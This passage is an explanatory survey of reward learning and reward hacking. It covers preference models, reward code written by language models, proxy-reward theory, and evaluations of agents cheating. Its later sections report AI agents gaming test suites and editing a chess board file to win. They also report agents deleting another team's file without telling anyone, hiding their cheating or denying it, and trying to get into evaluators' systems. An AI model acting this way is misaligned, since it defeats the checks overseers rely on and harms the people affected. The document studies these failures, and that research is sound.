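Here d is the predicted reward for blue on the right minus the predicted reward for red on the right. The differences in the two comparisons are d and −d, so the formula's probabilities for the two correct answers add up to 1. If the model gives 0.9 to one, it gives 0.1 to the other. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the best it can do is 0.5 for each, the same as tossing a coin, and collecting more answers doesn't help.

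Clip length also limits what people can judge. Someone who sees only two seconds of a robot shelving a cup can't tell whether it washed the cup first.

Most methods still add up one-step scores. Muslimani and colleagues observe that the majority follow the 2017 method closely. Their alternative changes the loss to limit the effect of answers that strongly contradict the model, but it still compares sums of rewards. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people also give reasons for their choices. This supplies more information per comparison, but both methods still use it to learn a reward for each step.

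### Do people add up rewards?

The formula also assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. One clip might show a car speeding towards a wall and end just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first contains no damage, so it has the higher total, but most people would probably prefer the second.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use this example to argue for a different measure, regret, which is how much worse the agent's decisions were than the best available ones. If actions have predictable results, then

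regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best return available from a state. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the steps towards the goal and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the steps away from it.

To test the two measures, the researchers taught people the rewards in a game about a delivery van and then asked them to compare clips. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret predicted the answers better, but neither measure did so well. A loss of 0.57 means that the typical probability given to people's actual answers was about 0.57.

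This is evidence against the assumption that people add up the rewards in a clip, but not against Markov rewards. The participants had learned a Markov reward, so the study couldn't reveal goals that depend on history. Regret is also a sum of scores that each depend on one state and one action, so it can't express the preference about the cups either.

The wording of the question may also affect the answers. Christiano and colleagues told their raters, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This would rule out marking down the car for a crash that hasn't happened yet. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested different wordings with nine people per group. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly towards total reward. In another experiment, the researchers taught people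 to compare total rewards in one game and then tested them in a new one. The trained people's answers still fitted total reward less well than untrained people's answers fitted regret.

Total reward causes a further problem when runs can end early. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it doesn't change which clip is predicted to be preferred. But it can turn a reward of −1 per step, which encourages the agent to finish quickly, into +1 per step, which encourages it never to finish. Comparing equally long clips can't show which reward is right. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks, although their stated reason was that such endings give away information about the task.

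### Reward models with memory

A footnote in the 2017 paper suggests using a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, so that the reward can depend on everything the agent has observed. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, tested such models on five tasks, training them on the total score of each run. In one task, an agent gets a reward for being in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key, but the state contains only its position. On this task, the mean squared error in predicting the total score was 7.76 for a model without memory and 0.39 for the design that performed best overall.

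The agent also needed the memory, as it does with a reward machine, so Early and colleagues added it to the state. Unlike someone writing a reward machine, they didn't have to specify what to remember. But all the scores came from a program with access to the true reward, and the researchers left tests with human judges to later work.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used real human comparisons. Their model computes a reward for each step from that step and the earlier ones in the clip, and gives each step a weight for its importance. The weighted sum of rewards then replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula. Policies trained on the different rewards, using fixed collections of recorded runs, had these average scores:

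| Tasks | No memory | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer | The task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Handling objects | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gain is large in the mazes and small in the object-handling tasks. But all these tasks already had a working reward, so the results don't show that the goals themselves depended on history. The memory may have helped because people judge a clip in order, and an early stumble can affect how they see the rest.

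More recent work also treats history as part of the preference. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a shift towards models that read whole sequences, which it says usually assume that all the answers come from one consistent judge. *RLAF* (2025) uses a finite-state machine to choose between parts of runs, learns a reward from those choices and reports that this often outperforms reward machines. This suggests that comparisons can convey a history-dependent goal, but the designer must already have a correct machine to make the comparisons. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead infers a machine from the comparisons. Unlike the Bradley-Terry formula, it allows for goals that a person can't rank against each other, but the learning problem is computationally hard.

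### Which action earned the score?

The plain sum in the 2017 formula helps by turning a judgement about a whole clip into a reward for each step. Without it, the learning algorithm needs another way to work out which actions deserve the credit.

Language-model training is the extreme case. Knox and colleagues note that its best-known applications use clips with a length of one. A person compares two complete responses, and the reward model gives each a single score. That score can depend on order within the response, such as whether it defines a term before using it. But the score doesn't show which of several hundred words made the response better or worse.

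Suppose a run involves 100 choices between a right option, which adds 1 to the final score, and a wrong one, which adds nothing. The agent chooses at random and sees only the final score. To find out whether an option is right, it can compare the average scores of runs with and without it. The true difference is 1, but the other 99 choices make the scores vary with a standard deviation of about 5. The agent needs about 200 runs of each kind to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.5. If every choice had its own reward, one run of each kind would be enough. With ten times as many choices per run, the agent would need about ten times as many runs.

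*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) studies learning from a single grade for each run. The grade can depend on the whole run, in which case the best policy may need a memory of its past actions.

Preference Transformer uses importance weights to help explain people's choices, but trains the policy on the rewards without the weights. This can change which behaviour scores higher. Suppose two behaviours each have two steps, weighted 0.9 and 0.1. If the first behaviour has rewards of 1 and 0, its weighted total is 0.9. If the second has rewards of 0 and 2, its weighted total is 0.2. Without the weights, the totals are 1 and 2, so the second behaviour scores higher.

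Early and colleagues measured the difficulty directly. One of their recurrent networks predicted only the total score of a run. To get a reward for each step, they subtracted the total it predicted before the step from the total it predicted after the step. They had trained it only on the totals for complete runs, so nothing ensured that these differences were right. On the key task, this network predicted total scores slightly better than the others, but its error on single steps was 0.010, almost as high as the 0.011 of the model without memory. The best network trained to produce a reward at every step had a single-step error of 0.001.

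The difference also affected what agents learned. In the hardest task, a spacecraft had to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off again and hover. The whole-run network again predicted total scores best, but agents trained on its rewards, or on those of the simpler of the two networks that scored every step, almost never hovered successfully. Only agents trained on the more elaborate step-scoring network, which passed the current state and action directly to the part that computes the reward, learned to hover reliably.

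## Reward code written by language models

Software built around a language model can automatically turn a sentence such as "make the humanoid run as fast as possible" into a reward program, train an agent on it and revise the program. This replaces much of the trial and error that people otherwise do by hand. Reward design remains difficult because someone still has to supply named variables for the program and a way to decide which trained agent did best.

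### Eureka's search

The best-known system of this kind is Eureka, from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Human-level Reward Design via Coding Large Language Models*. It looks for the reward program R that maximises

F(Train(R))

where Train(R) is the policy that reinforcement learning produces from R, and F, the fitness function, scores that policy. The search works like this:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations. It doesn't receive the existing reward.
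2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs.
3. The system trains a policy on each program and scores the policy with F.
4. It keeps the best program and records how the score and each term of the reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the best program and this record, and writes 16 new programs.

A search lasts five rounds. Ma, Liang and colleagues ran five searches per task, which makes 400 programs.

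Eureka can also start from a reward that a person wrote. In one task, two simulated hands had to pour from a kettle into a bucket, and the human reward led to success only 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4 kept the same variables but changed how the reward combined them:

```
human:    reward = 1 + pour - right - left
revised:  reward = 5*pour - 3*right - 2*left
```

In the human version, "right" and "left" are each the sum of the distances from that hand's fingers to the handle it should hold. The pouring term is zero until both hands are near their handles, then 0.5 − 2d, where d is the distance from spout to bucket. This is negative when d is above 0.25, so taking hold of the handles could lower the reward. The revision uses 1 − 2d and shrinks the two hand terms, which increases the weight of pouring relative to holding the handles about 20-fold. The success rate rose to 91 per cent.

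GPT-4's explanations of its programs aren't always right. It added what it called a penalty for large angular velocities to the reward for a hand that had to turn an object. Above a speed of 5, the penalty is e^(−10 × (speed − 5)), which shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 to less than 0.0001 at 6. The fitness score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and the search uses only that score.

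Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. The average uses a scale on which 0 is the result of training on the bare fitness function and 1 is the result of training on the human reward, with each task's score limited to between 0 and 3. The benchmarks' designers had tuned the training settings for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But the comparison also favoured Eureka, which used the fitness function to choose among hundreds of reward programs and was then judged by the same function.

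### Named variables and one-step terms

Eureka avoids the pixel problem because the environment's source code contains names, such as "fingertip_pos", for the quantities a reward needs. *CoRe* (2026) points out that methods of this kind often require the entire environment code. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, instead gave their model a list of a racing game's variables, and acknowledge that they put effort into naming and commenting them. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found that a model given a brief description of the environment sometimes mixed up the agent's actions or used variables that didn't exist, and that these errors disappeared when the description was complete.

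Most of the programs also have no memory. They compute several terms from the current step, multiply each by a weight and add them up. *MLREF* (2026), a successor to Eureka, builds its rewards as linear combinations of reusable modules. The programs in Wang and colleagues' study are an exception because they can store information during a run, which lets them give a bonus only the first time the agent picks up a key.

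Even so, one of those programs had the same flaw as the reward that made the bicycle circle. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the program gave it a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. On this task, the average success rate was 2 per cent without shaping, 58 per cent with a single attempt at writing the reward, and 98 per cent after up to three revisions. On another task, crossing a gap in lava, the single attempt lowered the success rate from 64 per cent without shaping to 38 per cent. Much of the benefit of revising may come from the accompanying warnings about typical mistakes. When the single attempt included the same warnings, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable gain from revision.

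Rewards that add several terms together cause particular trouble when a task has stages. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that a humanoid's reward for catching a basketball discouraged it from trying to throw the ball at the basket. They suggest telling the policy which stage it has reached, as a reward machine does.

### Six methods under equal conditions

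Researchers have proposed many changes to Eureka's search, usually testing them with different models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study published in October, rebuilt 14 methods in a common framework called BIRD and compared six of them:

- **Eureka** keeps the best program from each round.
- **RF-Agent** searches a tree of earlier attempts, as *RF-Agent* (2026) describes.
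- **REvolve** evolves several separate populations of programs.
- **R\*** also swaps terms between programs.
- **CARD** writes one program per round.
- **RDA**, from Lee and colleagues, ranks programs by showing images of the trained policy to a vision-language model.

The comparison covered 21 tasks from four benchmarks. Meta-World has a robot arm handling objects, Gym MuJoCo has simple simulated bodies, Assistax has a robot arm caring for a person, and HumanoidBench has a humanoid that must walk or crawl. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

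REvolve did best on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. No other method was consistently better than the rest. Later rounds of a search brought diminishing returns, probably because they mostly adjusted weights. In a separate test with Eureka, 16 programs written in a single round did about as well on seven of ten tasks as 16 written over several rounds with feedback.

The study then switched on 30 design choices, mostly one at a time, in up to three of the methods on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

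- keeping the policy from the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final policy
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- scoring programs by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its history

Among 30 useless choices, fewer than one would look clearly helpful by chance, on average. Showing the full source code and reporting the values of each term had no clear benefit, although both were central to Eureka. Ma, Liang and colleagues found that dropping the term-by-term report lowered the average score by 28.6 per cent. The two results may not conflict, because the earlier experiment used GPT-4 and different tasks.

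Simple additions were enough to beat all six methods. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and arrived at a recipe called ERA-U. It makes five additions to RDA:

- The language model describes its design before writing the code.
- The system keeps the policy from its best point in training.
- The vision-language judge gives finer-grained scores.
- The judge also receives numbers from the simulator.
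- A new program replaces the current best only if it scores higher.

A second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in ranking programs by the benchmark's own reward instead of the judge's ratings. ERA-S ranked first over all 21 tasks and ERA-U ranked second. The order was the same when the tasks used to develop the recipes were excluded.

### High scores for hopping backwards

The BIRD study also checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two of its authors watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully each one completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. In the table, scores and ratings run from 0 to 1, and the correlation is between their rankings.

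| Benchmark | Correlation | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two lowest correlations have different causes. In Assistax, the raters were too generous because the arm seemed to be in the right place and the clips often didn't show whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench, the reward was too easy to earn, since policies could get it for an appropriate posture and forward speed without moving in a way the raters would call walking or crawling.

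Nine of the 67 learned humanoid policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the learning algorithm wasn't the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the learned policies.

An Assistax policy for scratching an itch also scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy did badly on a separate Assistax reward based on human preferences, which could have exposed the problem, but the search didn't use that reward.

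The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose, so the exact correlations deserve little weight. The 95 per cent interval for Assistax runs from 0.00 to 0.76. The result for the humanoids is more certain, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the raters were highly confident in all 73.

### What a video judge misses

Having a vision-language model judge the trained policy's behaviour helps. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a humanoid trained with Eureka threw a package that it was instructed to push. RDA, which uses this feedback, at first produced a humanoid that leaned on the package with its torso. The judge reported that the hands had only weak contact, so the language model multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less. Over further rounds, the score for following the instruction rose from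 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's policy. However, these scores came from another vision-language model, which may miss the same errors as the judge.

A judge can't assess force from images that look the same whether the robot presses gently or hard. It can also miss a brief push if it sees only a sample of frames. The judge in the BIRD study received 20 frames from each run. If a judge received 20 frames from a 1,000-step Assistax run, a dangerous push lasting five steps would have about a one in ten chance of appearing in any of them, and that frame would show only a tool touching an arm. Speed is also hard to assess because it depends on the time between frames and the distance moved, which a judge may not know accurately.

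Vision-language models used as judges also miss things that are visible. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues asked people familiar with Gran Turismo to choose the better of two racing agents from video. The people agreed with one another 79 per cent of the time. A vision-language model's choices matched theirs 63 per cent of the time with video alone, and 74 per cent with added data on the cars' movements.

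Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, found a larger discrepancy for a four-legged robot that had to trot. A panel of three vision-language models gave two policies average ratings of 4.67 and 4.61 out of 5, but the first policy scored 86.8 per cent and the second 9.8 per cent on a measure that combined staying upright, speed, foot coordination and smoothness.

In the BIRD study, the judge was least reliable on the best policies. For high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for human ratings. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of that gap, but a judge that can't distinguish good policies from very good ones gives the search little guidance in its later stages.

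Giving the judge measurements as well as images helps, as the Gran Turismo figures show. But someone has to realise that force matters and include it in the measurements. A designer who realises that could also add a force limit to the fitness function.

### The case for generated rewards

The gains on benchmark scores are substantial. On 12 tabletop tasks, Lee and colleagues report success rates of 90 per cent for RDA, 87 per cent for Eureka and 74 per cent for the benchmark's dense human-written rewards. In Gran Turismo, three of ten searches produced an agent that finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long period.

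Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. This fits the Hungry Thirsty study, where participants ranked the four conditions sensibly but chose bad numbers. A search over hundreds of programs is well suited to finding better numbers, as long as the fitness function measures the right thing.

People are still useful for noticing when reward code written by a language model doesn't produce the intended behaviour. In Gran Turismo, all ten searches for reward code that used human comments between rounds produced agents that stayed within set limits on collisions and leaving the track. Only three of ten did when a language model wrote the comments instead.

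Ma, Liang and colleagues also tried replacing Eureka's automatic feedback with a person's comments while teaching a humanoid to run. The first policy moved in squat jumps, the second waddled like a duck and the third hopped on one foot. Each time, the person described the problem in plain words and GPT-4 revised the reward. GPT-4 once dropped an earlier correction, and the person had to ask for it again. The final policy ran at a speed of 5.58, compared with 7.53 for the best policy from the automatic search. Fifteen of 20 people preferred the slower policy, although a search that scored only speed would have chosen the faster one.

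## How optimisation turns a wrong reward into reward hacking

CoastRunners is a video game about a boat race. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the game to test reinforcement-learning agents, assuming the score would reflect how well an agent raced.

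OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

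The simulated cyclist also went in circles, but only because its designers had added a reward for heading towards the goal. In CoastRunners the fault was in the game's own score. This caused no trouble with human players because nearly all of them try to finish the race anyway. The agent had no such aim, so it found ways to score highly without racing well.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is possible for an agent to do better on the proxy reward and worse on the true one. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

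J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A driving reward that ranks a crash above staying parked is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. One proxy gives reward only for the attic, and another gives reward for the attic and the bedroom.

| Rooms cleaned | True return | Proxy: attic | Proxy: attic and bedroom |
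|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With the attic proxy, a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers its true return from 2 to 1, so this proxy is hackable. The other proxy gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen, but it is unhackable because it never reverses the true order of any two of the eight possible choices of rooms.

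The second proxy becomes hackable too if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the kitchen gives a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. Cleaning the attic in half of all runs, and nothing in the others, gives an average of 0.5 under both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent in a finite environment may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions at random, a proxy reward is unhackable in only two cases. Either the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

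The proof uses the same sum as the linear programming test, in which the reward for each action in each state is weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. A stochastic policy can change these frequencies by tiny amounts. Unless the two reward functions rank all policies alike, some small change raises one sum and lowers the other. With a fixed list of policies, the changed policy may not be on the list, as with the eight choices of rooms.

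For this reason, any finite list of policies has at least one proxy that is unhackable, expresses some preferences and still differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original proof also requires that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on a single line. Along a line, every reward that expresses a preference increases in one direction or the other, so two such rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in reverse.

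A restriction on policies helps only if it rules out small adjustments. The impossibility result still holds if the designer considers only policies that are nearly the best under the proxy, or only policies that almost always choose the same action.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. For example, a proxy for washing dishes would not reward a robot for solving climate change instead, but no robot is likely to do that while learning to wash dishes. The theorem means that designers can almost never completely rule out reward hacking, but it doesn't imply that every agent will hack its reward.

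### More capable agents in 2022

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what agents of different abilities do with a wrong reward. They used four simulated environments: road traffic that included some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine faulty proxies of three types:

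- **Misweighting:** the proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong weights, for example by penalising acceleration too little.
- **Ontological:** the proxy uses a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- **Scope:** the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area, such as speed on highways but not on local streets.

Pan and colleagues then trained neural networks of different sizes, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

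In one of these cases, a self-driving car had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while large ones stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the tenth car merges and they all drive at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it stays on the ramp and the others drive at 25, the average is 22.5, so the proxy reward is higher even though the tenth car never finishes its commute.

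Other kinds of ability had similar effects. Giving the cars finer control over their acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.

Greater ability sometimes helped. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks usually flew better and scored more points in the actual game. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes exploited bugs from flawed rewards because bugs are usually fixed by repairing the environment. It also notes that the boundary is unclear, since the reward and the environment together define the task.

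Pan and colleagues made the proxies wrong on purpose, so five failures out of nine don't show how often ordinary rewards fail. Whether some of these results count as failures also depends on whose objective is treated as the true one. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk more, and the true reward fell only because it measured the cost of treatment, including the extra insulin.

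The sudden drops are harder to dismiss, because a designer who tested only small networks would have had no warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector had an AUROC below 0.6 (0.5 is chance) on at least one of five tasks.

Checking that the proxy and true rewards usually rise and fall together would not have been enough either. In most of the cases that ended in hacking, the two had a clear positive correlation across 30 runs of the same policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), as summarised in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), uses this situation to define reward hacking differently. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference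 policy.

This definition requires an actual loss, whereas the one from Skalse and colleagues requires only a possible loss. It can also miss unwanted behaviour. The robots that learned to open the wrong drawer more often also opened the right one more often, so if the true reward counts only successes, they were not reward hacking by this definition.

To reduce reward hacking, *Correlated Proxies* proposes penalising the agent for visiting different situations from those the reference policy visits. The penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, so it is about twice as large for a correlation of 0.5 as for one of 0.9. This led to better true rewards in environments from Pan and colleagues' study. The usual penalty, on differences in the probabilities of actions, was hard to tune in some of them. A small difference in actions can have large effects. For example, one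 turn of the wheel can take a boat into a lagoon for the rest of the race.

### A reward that is right almost everywhere

Designers normally test a learned reward by measuring its average error. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Fluri and colleagues, which found that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the gap between the best possible true return and the trained policy's true return.

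Suppose a robot can be in 1,000 situations, all equally common in the test data. The reward model is right in 999 of them, but in the other it gives 1 when the true reward is 0. Its average error is 0.001. If the robot can reach that situation and stay there, it gets the maximum proxy reward at every step but no true reward. If it could otherwise have got a true reward of 0.9 per step, its regret per step is 900 times the average error.

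A low average does protect the designer if no situation is too rare. Suppose every situation makes up at least a share d of the test data. If the average error is ε, the error in any one situation is at most ε/d. The reward model can then overrate the policy it prefers by at most ε/d per step, and underrate the truly best policy by the same amount, so

regret per step ≤ 2ε/d

With ten equally common situations, d is 0.1, and an average error of 0.001 limits the regret to 0.02 per step. With 1,000 equally common situations, the same error gives a limit of 2, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1 per step when all rewards are between 0 and 1. A reward model that takes camera images as input must score far more situations than that, and most of them will never appear in any test.

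*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about language models. Even if a reward model is accurate on average for the answers people compared, training can push the language model towards answers that the reward model rates much too highly.

The harm also depends on how hard the system searches. In best-of-n selection, a simple form of search, a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. One answer in 1,000 might be worthless but get the top score, even if the reward model is right about all the others.

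| Answers written | Chance of keeping a worthless one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The reward model is the same in every row. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) shows that, in general, regret can grow roughly as √(ε²n), where ε² is now the mean squared error. Meanwhile, the kept answer scores at least as well as a fresh one with probability n/(n + 1), so the reward model's scores improve steadily.

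*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper bound on regret that grows with the reward model's largest error. It also tests a softer version of best-of-n, which selects less aggressively and can reduce the damage when the reward model is poor.

A bad answer can stall training without getting the top score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that this can happen if the answer scores above the policy's current average. If the average is 0.2, for example, the policy may get stuck near a bad answer that scores 0.5, even though the best answer scores 1.

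### Tests and graders for language-model agents

Language-model agents write software, operate computers and carry out other long tasks. Their work is hard to check for the same two reasons that robot rewards are hard to write.

One common check is a test suite, a program that runs the finished code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts lists, and the test suite tries three of them. The agent could pass with this code:

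```
if numbers == [3, 1, 2]: return [1, 2, 3]
if numbers == [9, 4]:    return [4, 9]
if numbers == [5]:       return [5]
```

A reward based on the tests gives code that returns stored answers as much as a real sorting function. Adding hidden tests would catch the stored answers. But if the agent copies a correct function from a file it was not allowed to open, no test of the finished code will detect the copying. The reward would need a record of the agent's earlier steps, just as it would to check that a cup was washed before it was shelved.

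*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a similar problem in a 2025 chess experiment by Palisade Research. The researchers told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine the models could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88 per cent of its runs, editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs. Someone who looked only at the final board would see a winning position but not how the model had reached it.

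Another common check is to have a person or a second language model grade a transcript or screenshot. A screenshot with the message "all tests passed" can look the same whether the agent repaired the code or weakened the tests. A grader that sees only the screenshot must then give the same score in both cases.

A transcript shows more, but it can leave out the consequences of an action. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A grader who saw only the amount of free space would have called this a success.

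Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning. When asked about it afterwards, they did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some called a forbidden action acceptable, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

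### How often agents cheat

In AISI's tests, models had to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers by breaking into a simulated computer system, but they could hack only within set limits. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside those limits or did something the rules prohibited, even if the attempt failed. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the machine that ran the test.

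The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, based on 475 runs per model. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because a language model counted the cases and may have missed some.

Unlike Pan and colleagues, AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. The two results are compatible because Pan and colleagues compared networks trained on the same faulty reward, while AISI compared finished products whose developers had also tried to train them to behave well. AISI warns that a more capable model can do more damage when it cheats. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

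Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026, covers newer models. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios use 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. These are the rates for five of the 20 models:

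| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last three models all come from Google, so the rate can vary widely within one company. The figures can't be compared with AISI's because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate therefore doesn't show that it would cheat less than GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's tests.

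Reward hacking also depends on the instructions and the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work.

### What caused the cheating?

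All these figures describe how models behave after training, so they do not show that a particular training reward taught them to cheat. A model may have cheated because training rewarded cheating, but it may also have misread the rules or taken an instruction to win too literally. AISI suggests that training methods strongly influence cheating, because capability alone doesn't explain the differences between models. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

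In Vaid's experiments, one cause of cheating was seeing another agent cheat. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent did. The effect carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, where 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had seen an empty record. Changing what an agent sees can therefore change how often it cheats, even when its training reward stays the same. The experiments do not explain why so many agents cheated before they had seen anyone else do it.

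To show that a reward is responsible for a behaviour, researchers have to train copies of the same model in the same way on different rewards, as Luo and colleagues did with the drawer-opening robot. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites research on training that amplifies reward hacking, and on models that learn to hack and then tamper with their rewards or misbehave more broadly. Given this research, faulty training rewards probably account for some of the cheating in current products. To measure how much, researchers would need the developers' rewards and a version of each model trained on rewards without the faults.

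## What the difficulty means for outer alignment

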